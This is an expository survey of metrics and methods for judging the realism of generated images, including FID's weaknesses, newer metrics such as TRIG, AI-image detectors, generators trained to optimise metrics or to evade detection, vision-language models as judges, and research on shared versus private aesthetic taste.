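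Xu and colleagues found a similar weakness by blurring both real and generated images. Slight blur hardly changed FID or KID, but after heavy blur both metrics rated the real photographs as less realistic than the generated images. Stein and colleagues, however, cite research finding that ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape. The two findings may be compatible, since a network can use fur to recognise a dog without being sensitive to whether the fur has the fine grain of a photograph.

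### Does FID agree with people?

In HYPE, Zhou and colleagues tested how well people could spot generated faces and compared the results with FID. If FID ranked the generators exactly as people did, its rank correlation with people's error rates would be −1, because better generators should have lower FIDs and fool people more often. Across six sets of generated faces, the correlation was −0.029. StyleGAN's small faces fooled people most often but had the worst FID, 131.7, while ProGAN's small faces, which came second at fooling people, had an FID of 2.5.

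This is weaker evidence against FID than it looks, because the correlation for the five sets other than StyleGAN's is −0.8, which is quite good. StyleGAN's FID of 131.7 is also suspicious. Its KID, which uses the same features, is 0.005, close to ProGAN's 0.001 and far from the 0.056 of BEGAN, one of the two weakest generators. But the KID figures may be unreliable too. Zhou and colleagues list exactly the same ones for tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, so at least one of the two tables probably contains a mistake.

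The comparison of two versions of StyleGAN on larger images of faces is easier to interpret. The truncation trick made the faces more convincing to people but less varied, and FID worsened from 4.4 to 13.8. FID penalizes a loss of variety, while people judged only whether each face looked real.

Stein and colleagues ran a much larger test on 41 generators, each trained on CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures of objects), ImageNet, FFHQ (faces) or a collection of bedroom images. They took 100,000 images from each generator. More than 1,000 paid participants saw one image at a time and said whether it was real or generated, giving about 207,000 answers in total. The researchers then compared people's error rates with common metrics computed using Inception and eight other feature extractors.

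Outside CIFAR-10, no common metric based on Inception correlated strongly with people's error rates. Diffusion models fooled people more often than any other type of generator on three of the four datasets, and about as often as GANs on faces, but GANs often had the better FID. A researcher relying on FID in those years could have concluded that diffusion models were behind when their images were already more convincing.

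Stein and colleagues measured the variety of images within each ImageNet class to check whether diffusion models had worse FIDs because their images were less varied, which would have justified the difference. Most diffusion models came closer than GigaGAN to matching the variety of the photographs, but many of them had worse FIDs than GigaGAN. Stein and colleagues also found that people were not mistaking unusual photographs for generated images.

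Replacing Inception largely removed the disagreement. Stein and colleagues recommend DINOv2, a network trained on a large, varied collection of unlabeled images. Its features usually reflect the whole structure of an image as well as the main objects. The choice of extractor mattered much more than the choice of formula, since the Fréchet and kernel distances ranked the generators almost identically when they used the same features. Some researchers have partly followed this advice. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) still reports FID but adds a Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features as a check.

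Even with a better extractor, a set-level metric won't agree completely with people's judgments of individual images, and it shouldn't, because it also measures how varied the images are. Stein and colleagues included a second version of DiT-XL/2 with stronger guidance, which pushes each image harder towards the requested class. People found its images harder to identify as generated, but the images within each class were more alike. Its FID was worse, at 17.24 compared with 2.80 for the ordinary version. It also scored worse than the ordinary version on the distance with DINOv2 features, though still very well. Someone who wants one convincing picture may prefer the more strongly guided version, but the ordinary version has an advantage for anyone who wants a realistic collection.

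FID can miss copying. A generator that reproduced random training photographs would have a nearly perfect FID, because its images would have the same statistics as the reference set. Stein and colleagues found exact copies in the output of most generators trained on CIFAR-10, but no conclusive evidence of pixel-for-pixel copying in the output of those trained on the three larger datasets. They also found that none of the metrics designed to measure memorisation did so reliably, and they recommend searching for copied images directly.

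### TRIG and the texture of photographs

Recent generators arrange objects well but often get fine texture wrong, such as the grain of fur or the surface of a leaf. TRIG, a metric from October 2026, is meant to measure this fault. To build it, Xu and colleagues started with the discriminator of a GAN trained on photographs of textures such as brick, grass and wood. They kept the early layers, which respond to small details, and discarded the deepest ones, which respond more to whole objects.

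The researchers then trained an additional part of the network on real photographs in which they had damaged some regions by blurring them, removing fine detail or adding uniform noise. The network learned to mark the damaged regions. They left natural blur and camera noise in the undamaged regions so that the network would not treat sharpness as realism. They did not train it on the output of any generator they planned to test.

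TRIG reduces each image to 128 numbers and compares the two sets along 1,000 random directions. For each direction, it places every image on a line, sorts both sets by position and measures the gaps between images of the same rank. It would detect the generator that produces only −1 and +1, because that generator's sorted values would differ from those of the photographs by about 0.54 on average.

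Xu and colleagues scored 12 ImageNet generators and a second set of real photographs against the same 50,000 reference photographs. These are five of the results, and lower is better in every column:

| Set of images | FID | CMMD (× 10⁻⁴) | TRIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second set of real photographs | 1.491 | 0.048 | 0.105 |
| RAR-XXL | 1.482 | 7.241 | 0.981 |
| VAR-d30 | 1.954 | 4.697 | 0.438 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.370 | 4.933 | 1.194 |
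| SelfFlow | 5.817 | 3.837 | 0.632 |

RAR-XXL's images are as close to the reference photographs as other photographs are when measured by FID, but more than nine times as far away when measured by TRIG. VAR-d30 had the best TRIG score of any generator, and its images are still about four times as far away as the other photographs. SelfFlow's FID is nearly four times as high as RAR-XXL's, but it does better on both of the other metrics. The paper's claim that the two real sets are closest under every metric is contradicted by its own FID figures.

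To check whether people agree with TRIG, Xu and colleagues used a published collection of 480 generated images that people had rated for realness. They sorted the images by rating into 24 groups of 20, then measured the distance between each group and 1,000 photographs. In a second study, 24 participants each compared 200 pairs of images and chose the one with the more realistic surface texture, or called it a tie. The pairs came from eight generators and two sets of photographs. If a metric agreed perfectly with people, its rank correlation would be −1:

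| Metric | Published ratings | Texture comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| FID | +0.27 | +0.47 |
| KID | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| CMMD | +0.04 | −0.68 |
| TRIG | −0.75 | −0.75 |

In both studies, FID tended to give better scores to the images that people found less realistic. But the comparison is unfair to FID, which researchers usually calculate from 50,000 images. The first study used groups of only 20, and the second used about 1,000 per source. TRIG is likely to suffer less from small samples because it uses 128 features, while FID uses 2,048. Both studies favour TRIG over FID for small sets, but they do not show how well FID would have agreed with the same people if it had been calculated from the usual number of images.

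The second study also asked specifically about texture, which TRIG measures. Its correlations come from only nine sets of images, and the uncertainty ranges for TRIG and CMMD overlap. RAR-XXL was not among the eight generators, so nobody has shown that people would agree with TRIG's poor score for it. The real photographs clearly beat the generators in the comparisons, so viewers could still see a difference.

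When Xu and colleagues kept TRIG's features but replaced its distance with the Fréchet distance, the correlations weakened to −0.59 and −0.60. These are still much better than FID's, which again suggests that the choice of features matters more than the choice of distance.

### Training a generator on its own test

Developers have optimised FID indirectly for years by using it to choose between designs and settings. Training a generator on FID directly was harder, because calculating the score requires tens of thousands of images, while a training step usually handles about a thousand at most. Borji describes a 2020 attempt to make the calculation fast enough. When Yang and colleagues calculated the distance from one batch of 1,024 images at a time, FID got worse, rising from 3.31 to 3.84.

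They solved the problem by keeping a running average of the features of recent images. At each step, the program uses that average to calculate the distance but adjusts the generator only through the newest batch. With this method, their largest generators reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet, while real photographs from ImageNet's validation set scored 1.68.

A generator can get a better FID than real photographs because the score compares a set's means and covariances with those of the training images. Any sample of real photographs differs from the training set by chance, while a generator can learn to match the training set's statistics more closely than such a sample would. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) described the FID between two sets of real images as a lower bound on what a generator could achieve, which was a reasonable assumption as long as nobody trained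 a generator to optimize the score.

Yang and colleagues also measured the distance with other feature extractors. For each extractor $\phi$, they divided the generator's distance from the training photographs by the distance of the validation photographs:

$$\text{FDr}_\phi = \frac{\text{FD}_\phi(\text{generated}, \text{training})}{\text{FD}_\phi(\text{validation}, \text{training})}$$

Real photographs therefore score exactly 1. The table shows what happened to a smaller generator after extra training on different features. SigLIP is an extractor trained on images and text, and the last column averages the ratio over six extractors:

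| Images | FID | Ratio with Inception | Ratio with CLIP | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generator before extra training | 3.31 | 1.98 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Trained on Inception features | 0.81 | 0.48 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| Trained on SigLIP features | 7.71 | 4.60 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| Trained on Inception, SigLIP and a third extractor | 0.94 | 0.56 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

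After training on Inception features, the generator produced images that were less than half as far from the training set as real photographs were when measured with Inception features, but 21 times as far when measured with CLIP features. Training on SigLIP features more than doubled the generator's FID, but Yang and colleagues found that the objects in its images had better structure than those in the version with an FID of 0.81.

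Seventeen people then compared grids of nine images and chose the one with higher visual fidelity, casting 2,929 votes across several comparisons. The best generator in the study had an FID of 0.77, well below that of the real photographs, but people chose the photographs more often.

The extra training improved the images, and people preferred the trained generators to the originals. Problems appeared when the researchers optimised the scores too aggressively. As a stress test, they trained one generator with steps 100 times the usual size. It reached an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and a respectable-looking FID of 2.09. But its images had unnatural colours and obvious faults, and its average ratio rose to 50.66.

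Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this effect "Fréchet hacking" in *AdvFD*. They searched for a single noise pattern that would improve a finished generator's FID when added to every image. The resulting pattern was clearly visible and made the images worse, but it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. They also tracked a generator as it trained on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, its Fréchet distance measured with Inception features fell by 29.4%, while the distance measured with CLIP features rose by 8.5%.

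Their remedy is to train a feature extractor alongside the generator. The extractor learns to increase the distance between real and generated images while the generator learns to reduce it, much as a GAN's discriminator and generator compete. This improved results measured with extractors that were not used in training. However, the trained extractor does not provide a stable measure for comparing generators, because it keeps changing.

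Any fixed metric may have the same problem once developers train on it. Yang and colleagues warn that their average over six extractors has blind spots too. *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026) extends the method to medical images.

### What a falling score shows

Suppose a generator's FID falls from 50 to 5, with the same reference set, number of images and resizing method. The averages and spread of its images' features are now much closer to those of the reference photographs. If nobody trained the generator to lower FID, this is good evidence of technical progress, because blurred, broken or repetitive images tend to raise the score. But we can't tell from FID alone how much of the gain came from more convincing images and how much from greater variety.

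Zhou and colleagues point out that alterations too small for people to see can change FID, so a change in FID doesn't mean viewers would notice a difference. A fall from 2.3 to 2.0 is therefore much weaker evidence of visible improvement than a fall from 50 to 5, and weaker still if the 2.3 and 2.0 come from different papers.

If the choice of reference images reflects taste, so does a lower score. Yang and colleagues trained two versions of a text-to-image model, one with photographic web images as the reference and the other with 60,000 stylised pictures made by GPT-4o. The second version picked up the stylised look. When those pictures are the reference, more stylised output scores better, even if it looks less like a photograph.

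When a generator's FID reaches that of held-out photographs, FID no longer distinguishes the generator's images from a fresh set of real ones. A better metric may still detect a difference, just as a more perceptive viewer may when another scores 50% in a discrimination test. RAR-XXL had reached this level of FID, but its images were still far from the photographs by CMMD and TRIG.

A score below that of real photographs shows that the generator matches the reference statistics more closely than a new sample of photographs would, but it is not evidence that the images are more realistic. A further fall from 1.0 to 0.7 could come from a pattern of noise. To keep measuring progress at this stage, developers need an extractor they have not used in training, and the score that real photographs get with it. They also need to show the images to people, because most of these results come from research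 models that generate ImageNet objects at 256 by 256 pixels, and a metric that works for those may fail on a full-size portrait.

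## Scores for single images and trained detectors

FID cannot rate a single picture, because one picture has no spread. Anyone who put it into the formula anyway would be treating it as a generated set with a covariance of zero, and the distance would reduce to

$$\|\mu_r - x\|^2 + \text{Tr}(\Sigma_r)$$

where $x$ is the picture's list of features. The second term is the same for every picture, so the formula would rank pictures by how close they are to the average photograph. An unusual photograph would score badly, and a bland picture with exactly average features would get the best possible score.

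A score for a set of images doesn't measure how realistic each image is. *RAISE* (Mukherjee, Dubey and Paul, 2025) reports an FID of 177 between 480 generated images and 120 photographs, but people's ratings of the generated images covered the whole scale from unrealistic to realistic.

The universal critic scores single images, but nobody can compute it. *On quantifying and improving realism of images generated with diffusion* (Chen, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) tries a simpler formula based on five statistics, such as the density of edges and the contrast between neighbouring pixels. The score is the area of a pentagon whose spokes are the five values. Photographs averaged 4.68 and generated images 2.38. But an extra finger on a hand barely changes any of the five statistics, so an absurd image can still score well.

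Other researchers let a network learn what to look for, either from people's ratings of how real each image looks or from records of where each image came from.

### Learning from people's ratings

Mukherjee and colleagues had 47 people aged 20 to 31 each rate 300 of their 600 images for realness, one at a time, on a scale from 0 to 100. The generated images all came from Stable Diffusion v1.5, an early text-to-image model, and the researchers chose them by hand to cover a wide range. Photographs averaged 77 and generated images 61. Of the 60 highest-rated images, 27 were generated.

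These ratings record how real an image looks, whatever its source, so a low rating for a genuine photograph is not a mistake. Although the ratings aren't preferences, taste may have influenced them because the scale's labels ran from "Bad" to "Excellent", words people also use to say how much they like a picture.

The researchers predicted the ratings by taking a network already trained on ImageNet and adding a small one that converts its features into an expected average rating. They trained it on 510 images and tested it on the other 90, where its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings. Their best version reached 0.68.

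Kaushik, Biswas and Paul (2025), in *Image Realness Assessment and Localization with Multimodal Features*, improved on this by adding text descriptions. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to describe anything in each picture that looked unrealistic. Their network predicts the rating from the picture and the description together. The correlation rose to 0.78, compared with 0.70 for the picture alone and 0.67 for the description alone. With only 90 test images, the margin of error runs from about 0.68 to 0.85.

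Mukherjee and colleagues report a consistency of 0.73 between their raters. The network predicts an average over more than 20 people, which is steadier than any one person's ratings, so its higher figure of 0.78 does not mean that it judges realness better than a person does.

Both networks may have learned a notion of realness specific to one experiment. When Kaushik and colleagues tested theirs on another collection, AGIN, the correlation fell to 0.42. A model trained on AGIN and tested on the original collection reached only 0.30. AGIN's raters had answered narrower questions, such as whether the scene could exist and whether the colours looked natural. A network trained only on Stable Diffusion v1.5 images also has no examples of the subtler faults in a 2026 generator's images.

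Kaushik and colleagues also built a program that maps where a picture looks wrong. It cuts the picture into overlapping squares and uses CLIP to compare each square with GPT-4.1's description of the fault:

$$r_k = 1 - \cos(u_k, v)$$

Here $u_k$ is CLIP's list of numbers for square $k$, $v$ is its list for the description, and the cosine is high when the two match. A square that matches "nonsensical text on the sign" therefore gets a low realness score. Each pixel receives the average score of the squares that contain it. The program does this with squares of 32, 64 and 128 pixels and keeps the highest of the three averages. Kaushik and colleagues describe this as choosing the best match, but the best match to a description of a fault has the lowest score, so keeping the highest may hide small faults.

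In the published examples, the maps mark a horse's reins and gibberish text as unrealistic. The researchers had no pixel-by-pixel human ratings to test the maps against. They also found that GPT-4.1's descriptions were often inaccurate, especially for distorted faces, and a map based on a wrong description will mark the wrong place.

### Learning from source labels

A detector can be trained without ratings, using only a record of which images are generated. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 126,600 images made by 26 generators from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v7. They matched these with the same number of real images on similar subjects and used the same eight image sizes for both groups. They also saved every image in the same file format, because a detector could otherwise have learned to tell the groups apart by file type.

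Their detector, MAFDNet, takes a 256 by 256 pixel square as input. Fixed filters remove most of the scene and leave the fine detail. One subtracts from each pixel the average of its neighbourhood, and another shrinks the picture to half size, enlarges it again and keeps the detail that was lost. A separate branch measures how strong the coarse and fine patterns are across the whole square. The network then outputs the probability that the image is generated. Its training objective is essentially that of a GAN's discriminator, except that the generators do not adapt to the detector.

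After training on 12,660 images, MAFDNet classified 88.5% of the other 240,540 correctly. The total variation distance between the two groups is therefore at least 0.77, by the formula for an ideal judge.

Some of that distance may come from how the real images were prepared and selected rather than from how the generators make images. Ding and colleagues cropped and resized the real images to fit the eight sizes, while the generators produced their images at those sizes. Resizing leaves traces in fine detail, which MAFDNet analyzes. The real images also came from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection that a program selected for attractiveness, so the reference set partly reflects taste. MAFDNet's accuracy was only 69.8% and 68.3% on two collections that other teams assembled, although unfamiliar generators could also explain much of that drop.

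A detector can be accurate without judging images as people do. *Human vs. AI* (2024) found that people concentrated on recognisable objects, while a detector responded mainly to fine details and the edges of objects. The areas people selected did not overlap significantly with those that most affected the detector. In an extreme case, a program could identify every image from a generator by an invisible watermark, without measuring how real the images look.

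### "People can't tell" and "nothing can tell"

Researchers often call generated images "indistinguishable" from photographs, which can mean that people cannot tell them apart or that no detector can either. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second. Players of the Microsoft quiz were right 62% of the time, while Roca and colleagues report that their own detector was right more than 95% of the time on both real and generated images. If its test images were comparable to those in the quiz, the total variation distance was at least 0.90, whereas the players' answers alone show only that it was at least about 0.23. The pictures contained plenty of evidence that the players did not use. The generators dated from 2024 or earlier, so this result cannot show that detectors still outperform people by this much.

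A detector's failure doesn't prove that nothing can tell, either. Ding and colleagues tested 15 detectors as their developers had released them, and most scored close to 50%. They then retrained the same designs on the new images:

| Detector | Generated images caught, as released | Photographs accepted, as released | Accuracy, as released | Accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.1% | 99.3% | 49.7% | 87.1% |
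| LTD | 3.7% | 96.3% | 50.0% | 87.1% |
| Effort | 9.3% | 86.0% | 47.6% | 70.3% |
| BSF | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50.0% | 56.1% |

AIDE went from missing almost every generated image to catching 88% of them, so the old version failed because of its training, not because the images lacked evidence that they were generated.

Three of the four released versions accepted nearly every image as real. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) attributes this to training on old fakes, which teaches a detector their particular faults, so it treats anything unfamiliar, including the output of a new generator, as real. A verdict of "real" is therefore weak evidence that an image is a photograph. If Effort examined equal numbers of photographs and generated images like these, only 49% of the images it accepted would be photographs.

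### New generators and damaged copies

A generator's release date does not determine how easily a detector catches its images. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), the released detector B-Free scored 98.9% on an old version of Stable Diffusion, 96.9% on ByteDance's Seedream, and 92.9% on Nano Banana Pro, but only 72.1% on GPT-Image-2 and 60.2% on GPT-Image-1.5.

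MAFDNet, whose training data included images from GPT-Image-1.5, distinguished that generator's images from photographs almost perfectly, and better than it did any other generator's. The hardest generator for one detector can therefore be the easiest for another, so a single detector's scores are a poor way to rank generators by photorealism.

Ordinary image processing can also hide the evidence that an image was generated. Ding and colleagues found that JPEG compression, shrinking, noise and blur affected nearly all the detectors. Blurring with a standard deviation of one pixel cut MAFDNet's accuracy from about 88% to 60%, and a standard deviation of two pixels reduced it to near chance. A one-pixel blur is hard to notice in a picture 1,000 pixels wide, so the detector's result can change when the picture looks almost the same.

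Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, tested 24 systems on images that had circulated online. They gathered 600 generated or edited images, each with evidence of how someone had made or altered it, and 638 photographs. The table gives averages for each type of system, with balanced accuracy as the mean of the scores on fakes and on photographs:

| Type of system | Fakes caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
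|---|---|---|---|
| Ten visual detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Six language models specialised in detection | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| Eight general-purpose models | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |

The best system, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 79.2%. On 37% of the fakes, at least three quarters of the systems answered "real". Some of the fakes were small edits that left most of a genuine photograph intact, so the test is harder than one with fully generated images. It still reflects what happens when someone checks a suspicious news picture better than a clean benchmark does. OmniAID, a detector that averaged 91% on eight other benchmarks, scored 62.5% on this one.

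### RealGen: training a generator to escape detection

If more realistic images are harder to detect, a developer could make a generator's images more realistic by training it to escape detectors. Ye, Zhu and colleagues did this in *RealGen* (December 2025). They argue that models of human preference are a poor substitute for detectors, because a candid snapshot can be very realistic and still get a low score for beauty.

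RealGen's training uses two detectors. Forensic-Chat, a language model that accepts images, looks for visible signs such as greasy skin, and OmniAID looks for traces in noise and fine patterns. A third score checks that the image still matches the prompt. For each prompt, the program makes several attempts and scores each one by

$$A_i = \sum_{k} \frac{r_i^k - \text{mean}(r^k)}{\text{sd}(r^k)}$$

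where $r_i^k$ is attempt $i$'s score on measure $k$. Training makes the attempts with high totals more likely. Ye and colleagues first trained a language model to rewrite prompts in this way, and it learned to add imperfections and phrases such as "shot on iPhone". They then trained the image generator itself, starting from FLUX.1-dev.

To test the result, they built RealBench from 1,000 captioned photographs, and each generator made images from the captions. Besides the two training detectors, they used two that had played no part in training: Effort, and OpenAI's GPT-5 with instructions to look for faults. GPT-5 also served as the judge in pairwise comparisons, choosing the more realistic of two images. In the detector columns, a higher score means that the detector found the images more likely to be real:

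| Generator | Forensic-Chat (used in training) | OmniAID (used in training) | Effort | GPT-5 | Wins against photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 41 | 21 | 15 | 43 | 13% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 76 | 34 | 6 | 71 | 34% |
| Nano Banana | 46 | 31 | 12 | 73 | 42% |
| RealGen | 71 | 38 | 32 | 93 | 43% |
| RealGen, rewritten prompts | 81 | 47 | 38 | 97 | 50% |

The first two detector columns are poor evidence that RealGen's images became more realistic, because training rewarded those scores and, as with FID, a generator can improve such a score without making its images look more real. The other columns are more informative. RealGen's score from Effort is twice that of FLUX.1-dev, and its win rate against photographs is more than three times as high. Learning to fool only the training detectors would probably not have had these effects. Training on preference models instead of detectors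 raised the win rate to only 19–23%.

Effort is a weak check, however. It gave GPT-Image-1 the lowest score of any generator in the study, while Forensic-Chat gave it one of the highest, so at least one of these detectors is a poor measure of how real those images look. Ye and colleagues' results also omit the detectors' scores for the photographs. RealGen's 38 on Effort would be excellent if photographs scored 40, but poor if they scored 95. And a detector left out of training may share weaknesses with those used in it. *Fusion Under Component Failure* cites research in which independently built software components failed together far more often than chance would predict. Training a new detector on RealGen's own images would be a stricter test.

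The pairwise comparisons provide the missing baseline of real photographs. Eight of the 13 models won fewer than 30% of their comparisons with photographs, so GPT-5's choices were clearly not random. It chose the photograph over FLUX.1 Kontext's image 96% of the time.

RealGen would win 50% of the time if GPT-5 could not tell its images from photographs, but also if GPT-5 reliably favoured half of its images and rejected the rest. Some of the photographs came from free photography websites, so a rough-looking "iPhone" picture could seem more realistic than a polished photograph. RealGen also had help from the rewritten prompts, which its competitors did not get. Without them, it won 43% of the time, about the same as Nano Banana.

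### AI models as judges of realism

GPT-5's choices measure photorealism only if they resemble people's choices. Studies of similar judges (vision-language models) find that their agreement with people depends on what they judge. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), the rank correlation between a model's ratings and people's was 0.70 for relevance to the prompt and 0.57 for whether the content made sense. The model was seriously weak as a judge of realism because it agreed with people about visible flaws less than people agreed with one another, and it was too lenient about unreadable text and bad joins.

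The judges do not always agree with each other either. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) had three models judge pictures with artificially added adverse conditions. It measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.69 between Claude and GPT-4o, but only 0.37 to 0.45 between Gemini and the other two. All three pairs agreed less on genuine images. A benchmark could therefore produce different results with a different judge.

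Repeating the test with the same judge would not reveal this problem. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (Mehmood, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on contrast, colourfulness and preference. The most self-consistent model was not the one that agreed best with people's overall preferences.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* provides the most direct comparison on realism, with 19 models and 1,667 adults judging the same portraits. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, above the 88.5% average for people in their twenties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 generated portraits but also labeled 23% of the real photographs as generated. Its d′ was 3.4, compared with about 2.3 for people in their twenties, so a strong bias toward answering "generated"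 hid much of its ability.

These verdicts can be unstable. Each model first saw four labelled example portraits, and about a quarter of its verdicts changed at least once across six runs with different examples. Some of these changes were ordinary variation between runs. Success on portraits did not carry over to news pictures, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 69.4% in Yu and colleagues' test.

A judge that is better than people at spotting generated images can be worse at measuring photorealism. Claude Fable 5 caught every portrait from both ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, so its verdicts could not show which generator was more convincing to people. Fifteen of the 19 models found ChatGPT-4o's portraits harder to detect than Imagen 3's, as people did. This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from only one comparison between two generators.

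General-purpose models also use information that has nothing to do with appearance. Yu and colleagues found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, judged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire to be fake partly because the real sign had survived the wildfire. When the researchers cropped the surrounding text and watermarks from 126 fakes, the share that general-purpose models caught fell by an average of 12.8 percentage points. Such clues are useful to a fact-checker, but a picture of something that never happened can still look exactly like a photograph. A researcher measuring photorealism should therefore remove captions and watermarks, and compare the model's judgments with people's on images from the generators she is testing.

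## How far people agree about which images look good

Preference votes have no correct answers, but researchers can measure how much people's preferences have in common. Two people may score an image differently because their tastes differ or because one of them was careless. To tell which, researchers in empirical aesthetics, the experimental study of beauty and taste, have people rate the same images twice. They attribute a difference to taste if it appears both times and to noise if it doesn't.

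In 2006 the psychologist Hönekopp introduced a way to divide the consistent part of people's scores into shared and private taste. Shared taste is how much the images differ in their average scores, and private taste is how much each person consistently departs from those averages. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) explains and applies this method.

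### A small example

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara rate three pictures from 1 to 7, and that each gives exactly the same scores a week later:

| | Portrait | Landscape | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Cara | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Each person's scores average 4, so nobody is more generous than anyone else. Ann gives the portrait one point more than the average and the landscape one point less. Six of the nine scores in the table differ from the average by one point and the other three match it, so the squared departures add up to 6. Any four departures in a two-by-two block determine the other five, so we divide by 4 and get a private variance of 1.5.

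The averages of 6, 4 and 2 have a variance of 4. With only three raters, private tastes don't fully cancel out, so these averages still contain a third of the private variance, or 0.5. That leaves a shared variance of 3.5. The private share of the total, called the beholder index, is

$$\frac{V_{\text{private}}}{V_{\text{private}} + V_{\text{shared}}} = \frac{1.5}{1.5 + 3.5} = 0.30$$

If the scores had changed between the two sessions, researchers would use the changes to estimate the noise and remove it.

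The index also depends on the choice of images. Suppose the three people rate pictures whose averages are 5, 4 and 3, and their ratings differ from those averages by the same amounts as before, so that Ann now gives 6, 3 and 3. The private variance is still 1.5, but the shared variance falls to 0.5 and the index rises to 0.75. The index rises because the pictures are closer together in general appeal, although nobody's taste has become more personal. Likewise, if all the leading image generators make attractive pictures, private taste could explain more of people's choices between them.

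### Faces, landscapes and art

Hönekopp found that private and shared taste contributed about equally to judgements of facial attractiveness. Leder and colleagues applied his method to 100 male faces and 100 abstract paintings, which 95 women rated in two sessions a week apart. About half followed their own taste, and the rest guessed what other people would like. In the first group, the private share was 36% for faces and 74% for paintings. These figures rise to 44% and 79% if private taste includes the tendency of some women to give higher ratings overall than others.

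The paintings varied less in general appeal than the faces, which raises their index. But the private variance was also about twice as large for paintings. If the paintings had varied as much in general appeal as the faces, the private share would still have been 53%.

In *Beautiful nature* (2018), Vessel and colleagues compared how much people agreed about the appeal of four kinds of image. People rated images in one task and rapidly pressed keys to keep their favourites on screen in another. In both tasks they agreed most about faces, then about natural landscapes, and much less about architecture and art.

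Researchers often measure this kind of agreement by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's, then averaging those correlations across raters. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* lists scores of 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.38–0.40 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. The score for faces is compatible with Hönekopp's result, because private tastes largely cancel out in a crowd's average. Even someone whose stable taste is half private would have a correlation of about 0.71 with that average.

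People agreed somewhat about artworks, with a score of 0.31, so the institute overstates the disagreement when it says that one person's favourite was likely to be another's least favourite. Vessel suggests that people may value similar features in faces and landscapes because judgements of these have more consequences in daily life. This can't be the whole explanation, since *On the beauty of vases* found a score of 0.64 for vases, which, like artworks, are made by people.

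An average rating can be very stable even when individuals disagree. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, researchers repeatedly split their participants into two halves and compared the halves' average beauty ratings for a standard set of images. These averages had a correlation of 0.976, but a typical participant's own ratings had a correlation of only about 0.40 with other people's. A poll of enough people will therefore produce nearly the same ranking each time, whether or not most of them agree with it.

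### What agreement and disagreement can prove

Agreement is evidence that people are responding to the same thing in an image. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people who rated the gender of unfamiliar faces agreed with one another (0.79) almost as well as with their own earlier ratings (0.87). For how dominant a face looked, agreement was 0.37 between people and 0.62 with their own earlier ratings.

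But agreement doesn't make a judgement correct. Most participants in Miller and colleagues' experiment mistook the same generated faces for photographs. With taste, agreement may only show that people have learned the same standard. The women who guessed other people's taste ranked the faces almost exactly as the other group did (a correlation of 0.98 between the groups' averages), but the correlation for abstract paintings was only 0.64. Leder and colleagues suggest that people know the prevailing standards for faces, such as smooth skin and youth. A generator that gives everyone smooth skin may win wide approval for following such a standard, but that approval isn't evidence that the standard is good.

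Disagreement also doesn't show that all tastes are equally good. Some disagreements seem to involve no error. Leder and colleagues give the example of a Jackson Pollock painting, which might remind one viewer of an untidy desk and another of an untidy life. Neither viewer has overlooked anything. In other cases, one viewer sees more than another. Sumner, in *School of Rembrandt, fake Vermeers, and AI art*, notes that van Meegeren's forged Vermeers fooled experts at the time, but says that even a mediocre critic can now spot the difference. If he is right, some of the earlier admiration came from poor discernment.

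Sumner knows which paintings are forgeries, and that knowledge may make them look worse to him. A fair test would show the paintings without labels to people who had never seen them. Even then, whether the people who preferred the real Vermeers had better taste would depend on the answers to questions Hume and Kant disagreed about.

### Guessing who made a work of art

Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, quotes two criteria that Boden proposed in 2010 for a program that makes art. People should be unable to distinguish its work from a human's, "and/or" should see it as having as much aesthetic value. People's answers on the first criterion can be checked, because each work has a known maker, but there is no such check on their judgments of aesthetic value.

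In 2024, the writer Scott Alexander ran a test on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in which about 11,000 people said whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, from Renaissance paintings to digital art. He also asked which pictures they liked. *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports a median score of 60%. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the answers in *Beauty Is Human* and found that people judged 63% of the human works and 42% of the AI works to be human-made, which gives a d′ of about 0.5.

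In Theis's terms, the test measures realism relative to human art, because its reference set consists of paintings and digital art. It doesn't measure photorealism, since a generated picture of a café by a river can pass for an Impressionist painting although nobody would take it for a photograph.

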